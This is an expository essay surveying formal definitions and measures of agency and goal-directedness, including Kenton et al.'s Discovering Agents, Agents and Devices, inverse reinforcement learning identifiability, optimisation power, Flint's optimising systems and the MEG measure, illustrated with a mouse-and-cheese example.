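This follows almost immediately from their definition of optimality. In an environment where success never happens, which they call the doom environment, every policy has zero probability of success, so every policy is optimal. The theorist can therefore describe a rock, or a device that moves at random, as believing that success is impossible and doing as well as anything could.

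That interpretation is useless, because it would fit any other behaviour just as well. A stricter test would require a teleo-environment for which the system's policy is the only optimal one, so that the beliefs and the goal determine exactly what the system does. But McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every deterministic policy, meaning one that never leaves an action to chance, passes this test too.

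The proof constructs the required environment. At each step, the system has a three-quarters chance of success if it has followed the given policy so far. Once it departs from the policy, it can no longer succeed. A system that always follows the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1, while one that departs on the first move succeeds with probability 3/4, and one that departs on the second with probability 15/16. Every other policy does worse than the given one, so the given policy is uniquely optimal.

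Under this description, the clockwork toy that always sets off to the right believes that it cannot succeed unless it goes right every time. The proof generalizes the method in Dennett's joke about the lectern.

Random behaviour can't pass the stricter test. A system that goes left or right on a coin toss is a mixture of one that always goes left and one that always goes right, and its success probability is the average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as the mixture, so the mixture is never the only optimal policy. If every policy is allowed, the systems that a goal can fully specify are therefore exactly the deterministic ones. A clock would qualify and an animal that varies its movements slightly at random would not, so determinism clearly doesn't separate agents from other things.

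The result changes if we compare a system only with others that share its limits. In a version of a well-known puzzle, a driver on a motorway with endless identical exits has to turn off at the second one, but has no memory and so can't tell how many exits have passed. A driver who always continues or always turns off fails. A driver who continues with probability c at each exit succeeds with probability c(1 − c), which is highest when c is one half. So among drivers without memory, tossing a coin at each exit is the only optimal policy, and it succeeds a quarter of the time. However, with this restricted comparison, we can no longer interpret the driver's beliefs as changing from one exit to the next by value-laden filtering.

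### Whether agents can still be detected

McGregor and colleagues call the result about deterministic policies a no-go theorem of a sort, and think it calls into question whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. The result certainly rules out the simple test of asking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some goal, because the answer is always yes.

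The same objection applies to Biehl and Virgo's definition, at least for deterministic machines. For any such machine, we can construct a POMDP whose hidden state changes exactly as the machine's own state does, and which rewards whatever the machine outputs in that state. If we interpret each internal state as certainty about the matching hidden state, both conditions hold. The two-state example shows that a machine can fail to solve a particular POMDP, but not that a machine could fail to solve any POMDP at all.

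Orseau and colleagues handle this problem better because they ask how probable a goal was beforehand as well as whether it fits. Writing down the goal "do exactly what this rock does" requires describing what the rock does, so an agent description with that goal is no shorter than the device description and has no advantage over it. Such goals were not candidates in the grid experiment, where the only goals were balloons.

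The problem recurs in their most general version, which allows every goal and every device that a program can express. Any device can be described as an agent whose goal is to behave like that device, with only a few extra instructions. Conversely, Orseau and colleagues note that any agent can be described as a device by adding a program that computes what the agent would do. The length of that program is fixed, however complicated the goal. So neither kind of description can ever be much shorter than the other, and which one fits better depends largely on how long these two additions are in the observer's programming language.

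The obvious solution is to count computing time as well as length. A device that works out the best move at every step then gets a lower weight, even if its program is short. Orseau and colleagues consider such a weighting, but see a danger that everything will look like an agent, because the agent description's planning time isn't counted. They suggest compensating by penalizing goals more heavily, for example with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). They don't derive the factor of two, so an observer who preferred a different factor could reach a different verdict in close cases.

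The meaning of the final number is also open to question. Bayes' rule compares hypotheses that can't both be true, but McGregor and colleagues regard a mechanical description and a description in terms of beliefs and goals as two explanations of the same behaviour, which needn't compete. AlphaGo's network is a long list of numbers, and it may also be right to say that it is trying to win. If so, it makes little sense to ask for the probability that the network is trying to win rather than being a list of numbers.

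The calculation withstands this criticism if we read its result as a saving in description length, which needn't be a probability of anything. For the direct path to the magenta balloon, odds of 940 to 1 mean that the agent description saves about 10 bits compared with the device description. That saving is a fact about the path and the two sets of descriptions. Orseau and colleagues come close to this reading when they say they are asking how much sense it makes to call a system an agent. But we can't infer from a saving of 10 bits whether the system is an agent unless we also accept Dennett's view that being an agent consists in being usefully described as one.

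McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework provides no way to judge which interpretations are better than others. They doubt that it is ever much use to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it must do exactly what it does, and suspect that the framework needs a theory of limited rationality. It also can't distinguish someone who believes that there are seven biscuits in a jar from someone who believes that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. These are the same fact, but a person might take longer to act on the second belief, or get the sum wrong. Such delays and errors could be good evidence of how a system pursues a goal, but a theory in which every agent is perfectly optimal can't represent them.

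## Testing whether behaviour adapts to its consequences

If someone moves the cheese to the left and allows many more trials, the mouse starts going left, but the clockwork toy still goes right. Kenton and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023) use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

The idea comes from Dennett, who described agents as moved by reasons. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. Dennett asks how well beliefs and desires predict what a system does, while Kenton and colleagues ask what it would do if conditions changed. Answering their question requires running experiments, or knowing the system well enough to predict the results.

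### Variables and mechanisms

The mouse's causal graph has three variables: its choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call these object-level variables. They give each one a mechanism variable, which fixes how it depends on its direct causes:

- The mechanism of the position is p, the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose.
- The mechanism of getting the cheese is q, the probability that the cheese is on the right.
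- The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's policy.

Carrying the mouse to the right-hand square on one trial is an object-level intervention, whereas changing the ice for every trial is a mechanism intervention, which the mouse can learn about.

Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For example, the physical law that relates temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Agents break this assumption, because the mouse's policy depends on the ice and on where the cheese tends to be. Kenton and colleagues therefore allow arrows between mechanisms and call the result a mechanised causal graph.

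The following values show which arrows an experimenter would find.

| p (ice) | q (cheese) | Value of going right | Value of going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

If the experimenter starts from the top row and moves the cheese, the mouse switches to left, so there is an arrow from q to the policy. Reversing the slip instead also makes it switch, so there is an arrow from p to the policy. If she does both at once, the mouse goes right again. In the bottom row, lowering q to 0.6 leaves the mouse's choice unchanged, so she can miss an arrow if the change she makes is too small.

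These arrows lead from the sliding and the cheese to the policy, even though the mouse chooses before it slides or finds the cheese. Kenton and colleagues note that this matches Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through a model of the future.

An arrow between mechanisms can summarise a process of learning, without anything travelling backwards in time. A bandit algorithm, for example, repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its choice and reward in the first round influence its policy in the second. If we leave the events of the first round out of the graph and treat the odds of a reward as the same in both rounds, an arrow runs directly from the odds to the policy.

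### Telling goals from means

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse wants only the cheese. To separate goals from means, Kenton and colleagues cut links in the graph using structural mechanism interventions, which change a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. For instance, the experimenter could give the mouse cheese on 60 per cent of trials, wherever the mouse ended up.

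They call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V terminal if it passes two tests, which I will label by what they detect:

- Goal test: V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it directly affects.
- Effect test: V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism once she has cut V off from everything it directly affects.

The goal test identifies what a system values for its own sake, while the effect test identifies what adapts in order to produce an effect.

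The arrow from the ice fails the goal test because the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it gets cheese equally often in both squares, it has no reason to prefer either one, so it stops responding to changes in the ice.

The arrow from the cheese passes both tests. The goal test requires no cuts, because the graph has nothing downstream of getting the cheese. For the effect test, the experimenter puts the mouse in the right-hand square on every trial, whatever it chose. The choice now makes no difference, so the mouse has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves. Getting the cheese therefore counts as the mouse's goal, at least relative to the variables in this graph.

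The effect test excludes some systems that merely react, such as a toy steered by a compass needle. If an experimenter keeps a magnet under the side where the cheese usually is, moving the cheese and the magnet changes which way the toy heads, just as it changes the mouse's policy. But the needle still turns towards the magnet if she puts the toy in the right-hand square on every trial, whichever way it heads. The toy's response doesn't depend on whether its heading affects where it ends up, so it is not an agent.

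### The two algorithms

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into a procedure. To draw the graph using Algorithm 1, the experimenter takes each pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair, and draws an arrow if the other responds. She then checks that every object-level variable has exactly one mechanism, and applies the goal and effect tests to each arrow between mechanisms.

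Algorithm 2 identifies agents from the graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility, something an agent values for its own sake, if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The algorithm identifies the mouse as one agent with one decision and one utility. The clockwork toy is not an agent because no arrows lead into its policy.

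The procedure as written could take a great many experiments, because to show that an arrow is absent, it has to try every combination of settings of the other variables. With ten two-valued variables, there are 90 ordered pairs and 256 combinations for each, or 23,040 comparisons. In the online discussion of the work, Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, which seems right for the number of pairs but not for the number of comparisons. More efficient methods exist, but they need further assumptions.

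*First-principles definitions of agents* (Baltieri, 2023) also lists the difficulty of intervening in the real world as a limitation. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, replied to the worry that such algorithms are impractical by saying that their practicality is "almost irrelevant", because the main aim is to clarify concepts. On this view, the algorithms are mostly useful as thought experiments. For example, an engineer who knows how a thermostat works can say what it would do without trying 23,040 combinations.

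### What the guarantee depends on

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover a system's true decisions, utilities and agents if it meets five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision that affects one of its own utilities, and its decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from those of other agents. Otherwise, Algorithm 2 can merge two agents or miss one.
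2. Agents respond optimally to every mechanism intervention, which means that they must be able to learn of it. A mouse that hasn't noticed that the cheese has moved will keep going right, like the toy.
3. Agents always break ties in the same way. When the experimenter puts the mouse in the right-hand square on every trial, all policies are equally good. If the mouse still turned towards the cheese's usual side out of habit, the arrow from the cheese would fail the effect test and the algorithm would miss the mouse.
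4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. If anything else adapted for the sake of an effect, the algorithm would wrongly label it a decision.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. If she could only vary q between 0.6 and 0.9, moving the cheese would never change the mouse's best choice, and she would find no agent.

Optimal play is the least realistic assumption, but detecting an agent requires much less than that. A mouse that picks the better side on only 80 per cent of trials still changes its policy when the cheese moves. Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 finds every decision, although it may then also report decisions that aren't there.

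Imperfect agents cause more trouble when we try to identify what they want. Suppose the mouse keeps responding to the ice for weeks after the mouse's position has stopped affecting whether it gets cheese. The algorithm would then count the mouse's position as a utility. The mouse may have come to like one of the squares for its own sake, or it may just be slow to learn, and the experimenter can't tell which without waiting longer.

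The theorem assumes that only decisions adapt for the sake of an effect, which is close to the definition of an agent. It therefore shows that the algorithms apply the definition correctly, but not that the definition is correct. Someone who thinks that an agent needs beliefs, or a metabolism, can accept the proof and still deny that some of the things the algorithms find are agents.

### Recommendations, critics and shared goals

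Kenton and colleagues use the method to check earlier causal diagrams of AI systems. One diagram represents a system that recommends online content, which might push users towards extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. They concluded that the system would then have no incentive to change users' opinions.

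But suppose developers fit the user model to past users' clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the system's recommendations. The system is adapting to its own influence on people, so that influence is no longer just a side effect. The original diagram doesn't show this because it leaves out where the user model came from.

Another example is an actor-critic system, in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. If someone changes what the actions do but holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor's behaviour doesn't change. If the critic can adapt, it revises its predictions, and the actor's behaviour then changes too. The algorithms therefore identify two agents, an actor whose objective is a high predicted score for its action and a critic whose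 objective is accurate predictions.

Neither part has reward itself as its utility, yet together they clearly steer towards it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a coarser graph without the critic would show a single agent that maximises reward. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves that this single-agent model is a valid simplification of the detailed one. It also applies the approach to treating several individuals as one agent, as one might treat a firm.

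Two agents that share a utility violate the first assumption. In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly, and both have the same utility. Algorithm 1 still draws the right graph, but Algorithm 2 assigns all the decisions to one agent. It groups decisions by the utilities they serve, so it can't distinguish two agents with the same goal from one agent that decides several times. Kenton and colleagues hope a condition on what the decision-maker remembers could separate the two cases.

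The algorithms can also miss an agent if its actions affect only someone else's utility, as can happen in deterrence. Suppose a country would gain nothing by retaliating against an attacker, but a known policy of retaliating would prevent the attack. Since no path leads from the act of retaliation to the country's own utility, Algorithm 2 would label the country's decision a chance variable.

### Thermostats and their makers

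When a thermostat turns on the heat, its output changes but its policy, "heat below 20 degrees", stays the same. To test whether the policy would adapt, Kenton and colleagues imagine that the heater cools the room instead of heating it. The thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room got cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. If its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

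They reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Once developers freeze the policy after training, it generally won't adapt if the effects of its actions change, and so isn't an agent. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

The lookup table fails for the same reason, although the person who fills it in passes. A bacterium probably fails too. If sugar became poisonous, an individual bacterium would presumably keep swimming towards it, even if its lineage eventually evolved not to. Everitt argues similarly that a spinal reflex reflects "an agentic decision by evolution", because the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He contrasts such reflexes with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment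 without evolving again.

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, though they admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient. This helps explain why a thermostat seems to have a purpose and a rock in a pipe doesn't. It also separates two predictions that are easy to confuse: what this thermostat will do if someone replaces the heater, and what next year's model will do.

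However, we learn very little about the thermostat by testing it together with its maker. If people had longer legs, carpenters would make higher chairs, so a chair together with its carpenter also passes. So does the clockwork toy, together with a toymaker who wants it to reach the cheese. These combinations pass because the maker is already an agent. The test separates things made for a purpose from accidents like the rock, but it gives no reason to think that a thermostat is more of an agent than a chair. Reinforcement learning is a better case for including the creation process, since no component of the training process has to be an agent by itself.

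A frozen policy fails the test because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. While its actions have their usual effects, however, it could still pursue a goal skilfully across a wide range of situations and do a lot of harm. Kenton and colleagues say that the creation process often belongs in the analysis when the purpose is to detect goal-directed behaviour. A safety assessment that uses the test should therefore consider how the system was created as well as the finished system.

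### Fixed networks that adapt

Some neural networks have fixed weights (the numbers set during training) but adjust their behaviour to information in their context (the text or other input they can currently draw on). Suppose such a network plays the mouse's game for 200 rounds in one context, and after each round it is told where it ended up and where the cheese was. It soon settles on the better side, although its weights haven't changed. Whether it is an agent depends on what counts as its policy.

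If we define a network's policy as the rule that maps everything in its context to its next move, that rule never changes, so the network is not an agent. This definition would probably exclude humans too, because a person could also be described by a fixed rule that maps everything that has ever happened to her to what she does next, with learning built into the rule.

Alternatively, the network's policy could be the rule it follows in a single round, which earlier rounds can change. The network can then be an agent. The bandit algorithm supports this reading. It is also a fixed program, yet Kenton and colleagues treat its choice as a decision because its experience in one round affects its policy in the next. But if someone clears the network's context after every round, the network can no longer adapt and stops being an agent.

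Adjusting to the context doesn't show that a network tracks the effects of its choices, because it might simply go to whichever side has had the cheese most often. To check, the experimenter can reverse the slip so that the network usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. A network that only follows the cheese's usual side will keep choosing that side and usually miss the cheese, while one that tracks the effects of its choices will switch.

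A thermostat could pass in the same way if an engineer gave it a memory and the rule "if the room cools faster when the output is on than when it is off, reverse the output". It could then adjust to a heater that cools the room. A rule that reversed the output whenever the room got colder wouldn't be enough, because the thermostat would respond to the weather even if it were disconnected from the heater. So on this account a fixed program of a few lines can be an agent, while a frozen policy that plays chess very well may not be.

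### Disputes over what counts as a policy

Ryan Carey, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' online summary, thinks the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. But in a physical system, he says, one first has to decide what counts as a policy, and he doubts that question has an objectively right answer. He concludes that the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it.

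Everitt agreed that the method relies on this division, but replied that repetition provides a natural way to draw it, as in the bandit example. What stays the same across rounds belongs to the mechanisms, and what happens within a round belongs to the object level. This answer works well for the mouse, and for the network once we have decided what a round is, but it is less helpful for an animal that never faces quite the same situation twice. Baltieri asks whether agency should require repeated observations at all.

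MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Two of them, MacDermott and Everitt, also worked on the original paper. They describe a mouse that sees where the cheese is and then usually goes towards it. A modeller can treat the cheese's location as an ordinary variable or as a mechanism without changing the causal structure, but the algorithm finds an agent only if she treats it as a mechanism. They also object that the algorithm gives a yes-or-no answer and requires the modeller to include the agent's utility among the variables.

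The objection about labels is correct, but seeing the cheese still differs from learning where it tends to be, because learning requires memory. An experimenter can also leave the labels alone and reverse the slip, to test whether the mouse learns to step away from the cheese it sees. MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of degree that doesn't need mechanism variables, but they acknowledge that its results may not hold outside the conditions where it was taken. They suggest that interventions like those in the original paper might distinguish a system's true goals from goals that merely fit its behaviour so far.

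According to the Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes several of the original authors, Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that a system needs a causal model to generalise robustly when conditions change. *General agents contain world models* (2025) warns that this result makes it easy to argue in a circle. Assuming that an agent adapts well under interventions is practically the same as assuming that it has a causal model of the world, so a proof that it has one risks being circular if it starts from that assumption. The adaptive thermostat has a very small causal model, a record of whether its output warms or cools the room.

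## Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

A mouse that finds the better side on 80 per cent of trials and a mouse that finds it every time can both pass the adaptation test in *Discovering Agents*, but the second seems to pursue the cheese more strongly. To quantify that difference, an observer needs a goal to measure against, and she can't determine one from the mouse's behaviour alone, however long she watches.

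### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Every policy is optimal for a utility function that gives every outcome a score of zero, just as every policy was optimal in McGregor and colleagues' doom environment.

This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a system's reward function (in effect, its utility function) from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, which always include the zero function. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the early methods looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero function, under which the margin is zero, but not a function that gives 1 for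 doing exactly what the system does and 0 for anything else, which is the same construction McGregor and colleagues used in their proof.

Watching the system in more situations helps if the observer already knows how it turns goals into actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that choose partly at random, taking better actions more often but not always the best one. They prove that an observer can recover such an agent's reward function, up to a constant, by watching it act either in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience about future rewards.

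Human errors are less tidy than this. People forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, and an observer doesn't know in advance which of their actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore split behaviour into two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases.

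Imagine a mouse that can see the cheese and always goes to it. At least four pairs produce this behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest reward | 1 for getting the cheese |
| Chooses the action with the lowest reward | −1 for getting the cheese |
| Goes towards the cheese, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step towards the cheese |

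The second mouse hates cheese and is as bad as possible at avoiding it. In the earlier example, an interpreter could explain the mouse's choice by reversing both its desire and its belief, but might then have to attribute more and more false beliefs to it. Here the mouse sees everything correctly, and this pairing of desire and ability predicts the same behavior as the first pairing, wherever the cheese is.

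The same freedom makes it impossible to tell a goal from an error. Suppose the mouse ignores the cheese whenever a radio is playing. It may want the cheese and get distracted by the noise, or it may want cheese only in silence and plan perfectly. Both explanations fit everything it does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the silly pairs. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose that the shortest description of a person's policy takes a million bits. Applying a pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much shorter than a million bits. The pair "always follow this policy, and value nothing" is only slightly longer than the policy, so it is close to the minimum. The sensible pair is probably longer, since it also has to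 specify what the person would do if she had other goals. Reversing both halves of the sensible pair takes only a few more bits.

This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this, and how to define a reasonable language is an open problem. Still, it would be odd to rely on a specially chosen language to infer that mice like cheese.

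They conclude that an observer must make assumptions about the planner or the reward that she could not have learned from the behaviour. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Any score for goal pursuit will therefore depend on an assumed goal, an assumed way of pursuing it, or both. The proposals below differ in what they assume.

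### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, assumes that we know the system's preferences and asks how small a target it hit. List all the possible outcomes, and count those that are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the outcome that occurred. Then

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good)

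An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, and an outcome in the top half scores 1 bit. If the outcomes aren't equally likely to begin with, the measure replaces the count with the chance of doing at least this well without any optimisation.

The preferences can't come from the outcome itself. Suppose 30 coin flips land in some random-looking order. A mind that wanted exactly that order would have exercised 30 bits of optimisation power, but describing the order also takes about 30 bits, so supposing such a mind explains nothing. Yudkowsky requires that a goal shorten the description of the outcome by more bits than it takes to describe the goal. He also requires that no better description make the goal unnecessary. For example, if a coin always lands heads, saying so is enough, and we don't need to add that it wants to land heads. These conditions require a comparison like the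 one in *Agents and Devices*, with the same difficulty that the result depends on which descriptions an observer has thought of.

Optimisation power is also a poor guide to effort. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. It could vaporise the coin and then search the universe for signs that it had been tricked, and it would still score about 1 bit. By contrast, printing 10 million binary digits in which no two neighbours are the same takes only a few lines of code, but it scores 9,999,999 bits because only two strings qualify. Far more strings of that length encode a pleasant song when played as an audio file, so producing one scores less, although composing a song is much harder.

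Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string looks easy only because people see the pattern at once. Someone who had to guess strings, and learned only whether each guess was right, would find it the harder task. This seems correct, and it shows that the number measures the size of the target, not how hard the target was for a particular system to hit.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how strong the evidence for an agent is. One commenter pointed out that if every agent that might be present would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence that no agent was involved, even though an outcome that good would rarely happen by chance.

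The score depends heavily on the baseline, as a ball in a bowl shows. Divide the bowl into 1,024 patches of equal area, and suppose we treat the ball as preferring lower positions. If the baseline makes every patch equally likely, a ball that comes to rest in the lowest patch scores 10 bits. With patches a quarter of the size, it would score 12. But if the baseline is where balls in bowls usually end up, it scores almost nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the choice of baseline explicit by including a default distribution over outcomes, which may represent what would happen if the agent did nothing. What doing nothing means is fairly clear for a mouse but not for a ball, because there is no natural way to remove the ball's rolling while keeping the rest of the physics the same.

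### Returning to a target after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) looks at how a system behaves on the way to its final state, instead of how unlikely that state is. He calls a system an optimising system if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. This definition doesn't require the system to have preferences or a mind, and it applies to the whole physical set-up, including whatever is being changed.

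One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result. Similarly, if someone knocks down a wall on a building site overnight, the builders put it up again in the morning. By contrast, a satellite that gets a small push stays in its new orbit, so the satellite and the Earth are not an optimising system.

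A ball and a bowl are one, because the ball reaches the bottom from any starting point and rolls back if someone moves it. Flint accepts this but considers it a weak case. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball, whereas a robot that wanted the ball at the bottom would lift it over. He treats optimisation as a matter of degree, according to how many kinds of disturbance a system can overcome and how large they can be. (Babcock and McShea's persistence and plasticity describe much the same behaviour.)

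*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) argues against the idea that a system optimises something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or did something random. The paper uses the example of a bottle cap, which Filan credits to Abram Demski. Without the cap, the water in the bottle would probably evaporate or spill. By this standard the cap is optimising the amount of water in the bottle, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

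Suppose that without the lid, the water would stay in the bottle only once in 1,024 times. Yudkowsky's formula then gives the lid 10 bits, as many as the ball received for reaching the bottom of the bowl. His further condition excludes the lid, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "something that wants to keep water in". Filan agrees that the lid should be excluded but is uneasy about the reason. A real optimiser might have flaws that make its source code the best way to predict it, and it seems wrong that someone reading the code should stop it from being an optimiser.

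Flint excludes the lid without comparing descriptions. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If someone moves a drop to the table, it doesn't go back. The rock in the pipe also fails because it doesn't return if someone moves it. A thermostat together with its room passes, since the temperature returns to 20 degrees from a wide range of starting points.

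Flint's definition therefore handles the bottle cap better, but it doesn't specify how much smaller the target set must be than the basin, and it also counts the ball as an optimising system. He intends the definition to be broader than agency. He counts a tree as an optimising system because it grows back after someone cuts off a branch, but he doesn't consider it a goal-directed agent.

A liver is a harder case for both approaches. Filan observes that if his liver were missing or behaved very differently, he would be dead and his bank balance would be much lower. It is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him richer. Yet calling the liver an optimiser of his bank balance would be absurd. Livers are complicated, so this time we can't rule them out by giving a short mechanical description.

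Flint rejects the question of which part of a system is doing the optimising. In his view, a person, her liver and the economy together form an optimising system that moves towards a high bank balance, and asking which part is optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This may be right for trees and orbits, but identifying agents requires knowing which part of the system is the agent. Flint notes that when a robot moves a vase, tiny changes to the robot's memory can redirect the whole system to a different target, while no comparably tiny change redirects a ball in a valley. He suggests that parts like this may have something in common with agents. A liver doesn't seem to be such a part, since small changes to it would make a person ill without changing what she is saving for.

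Filan later found that comparing a system with its absence can also miss real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he adapts Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments about moral responsibility to describe optimisers that make no difference to the outcome. Suppose a guard dog keeps foxes out of a yard, and a second dog, asleep in the barn, would take over if the first one left. Removing the first dog would not let any foxes in, even though that dog is guarding the yard. Filan thinks a better definition would refer to how a system works inside, so that someone could recognise an optimiser without running it.

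### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues also use only behaviour, but they measure how well an observer could predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal with some unknown degree of competence, rather than how well the system succeeds. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

The observer first picks out the system's decisions in a causal graph, along with a utility function that represents the goal. Then, for each level of expected utility that any policy could reach, she finds the most random policy that reaches it. She considers every level, not only the optimal one, because a system can pursue a goal clumsily. Choosing the most random policy lets her assume nothing about the system except how well it does. This is the principle of maximum entropy, where entropy is a measure of randomness.

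She now has a whole range of predictors, from hopeless to perfect. The score compares the best of them with a guess that all options are equally likely:

MEG = the highest value, over all the predictors, of the average of log₂ P(choice) − log₂ (1/n)

Here P(choice) is the probability the predictor assigned to the system's choice, and n is the number of options. If there are several decisions, their terms are added.

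In the simplest case, the cheese is in the right-hand square, the floor is dry, and the mouse chooses once. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. A policy that chooses right with probability c has an expected utility of c, so there is exactly one predictor for each level of success. If the mouse itself chooses right with probability r, its score is the highest value, over all c, of

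r log₂ c + (1 − r) log₂ (1 − c) + 1

The best predictor has c equal to r. A mouse that chooses at random scores −1 + 1 = 0. If it chooses right with probability 0.8, the score is 0.8 × (−0.322) + 0.2 × (−2.322) + 1, or about 0.28 bits. If it always chooses right, the predictor is certain and correct, so the score is 1 bit, the maximum for a single choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues get the same results for a mouse that sees the cheese on either side and goes towards it with these probabilities, but they report 0.19 and 0.69 because they use natural logarithms.

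Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the mouse's behaviour, so it shouldn't change the mouse's score. MEG meets this requirement because its predictors cover every level of success and don't depend on the units. An older method turns utilities directly into probabilities, making the better action more likely when the difference in utility is larger. By that method, a mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.82 bits if the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, but 0.97 bits if the values are 2 and −2.

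The score is also zero for any goal that the system can't affect, because all policies then achieve the same result and only the random predictor is left. A thermostat therefore scores zero for room temperature once someone cuts the wire to the boiler. It still counts as an agent under Biehl and Virgo's definition, so MEG seems closer to what people mean by pursuing a goal in the actual world.

### Avoiding the cheese

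A mouse that always goes left, away from the cheese, also scores 1 bit. The predictors include policies that do worse than chance, and the worst of them goes left every time. It predicts this mouse perfectly. The scores are the same on both sides of one half:

| Probability of choosing right | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

MacDermott and colleagues defend this. They say the score measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance on a utility function is an accident, and that always missing the cheese is as suspicious as always finding it. They add that anyone who disagrees can give a negative score to policies that do worse than random ones. They kept the unsigned version for simplicity.

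The defence works if the question is whether the mouse cares about cheese at all, whether by seeking it or avoiding it. If the question is how strongly the mouse pursues cheese, a mouse that avoids it should not get the maximum score, and the negative score is better. The sign matters less when nobody knows the goal in advance, because the observer can describe the mouse that avoids cheese as pursuing its absence. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, a behavioural score also can't separate a cheese-lover that plans well from a cheese-hater that plans perfectly badly, because the two behave identically. Someone who adds the minus sign is assuming that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which the unsigned score doesn't require.

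### When nobody knows the goal

Often an observer suspects that a system is pursuing something but can't say what. MacDermott and colleagues let her supply a class of utility functions and give the system the highest score it gets for any of them. She can instead name some target variables and allow every utility function over them. With cheese as the target, this leaves only three functions that differ in any important way, corresponding to a mouse that likes cheese, dislikes it, or doesn't care.

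The right targets sometimes include things that the system's choices don't affect. Suppose a robot fetches whatever object its owner names. If the target is only the object it brings back, its behaviour looks erratic. If the target also includes the owner's request, a utility function that rewards bringing the requested object predicts the robot's behaviour very well.

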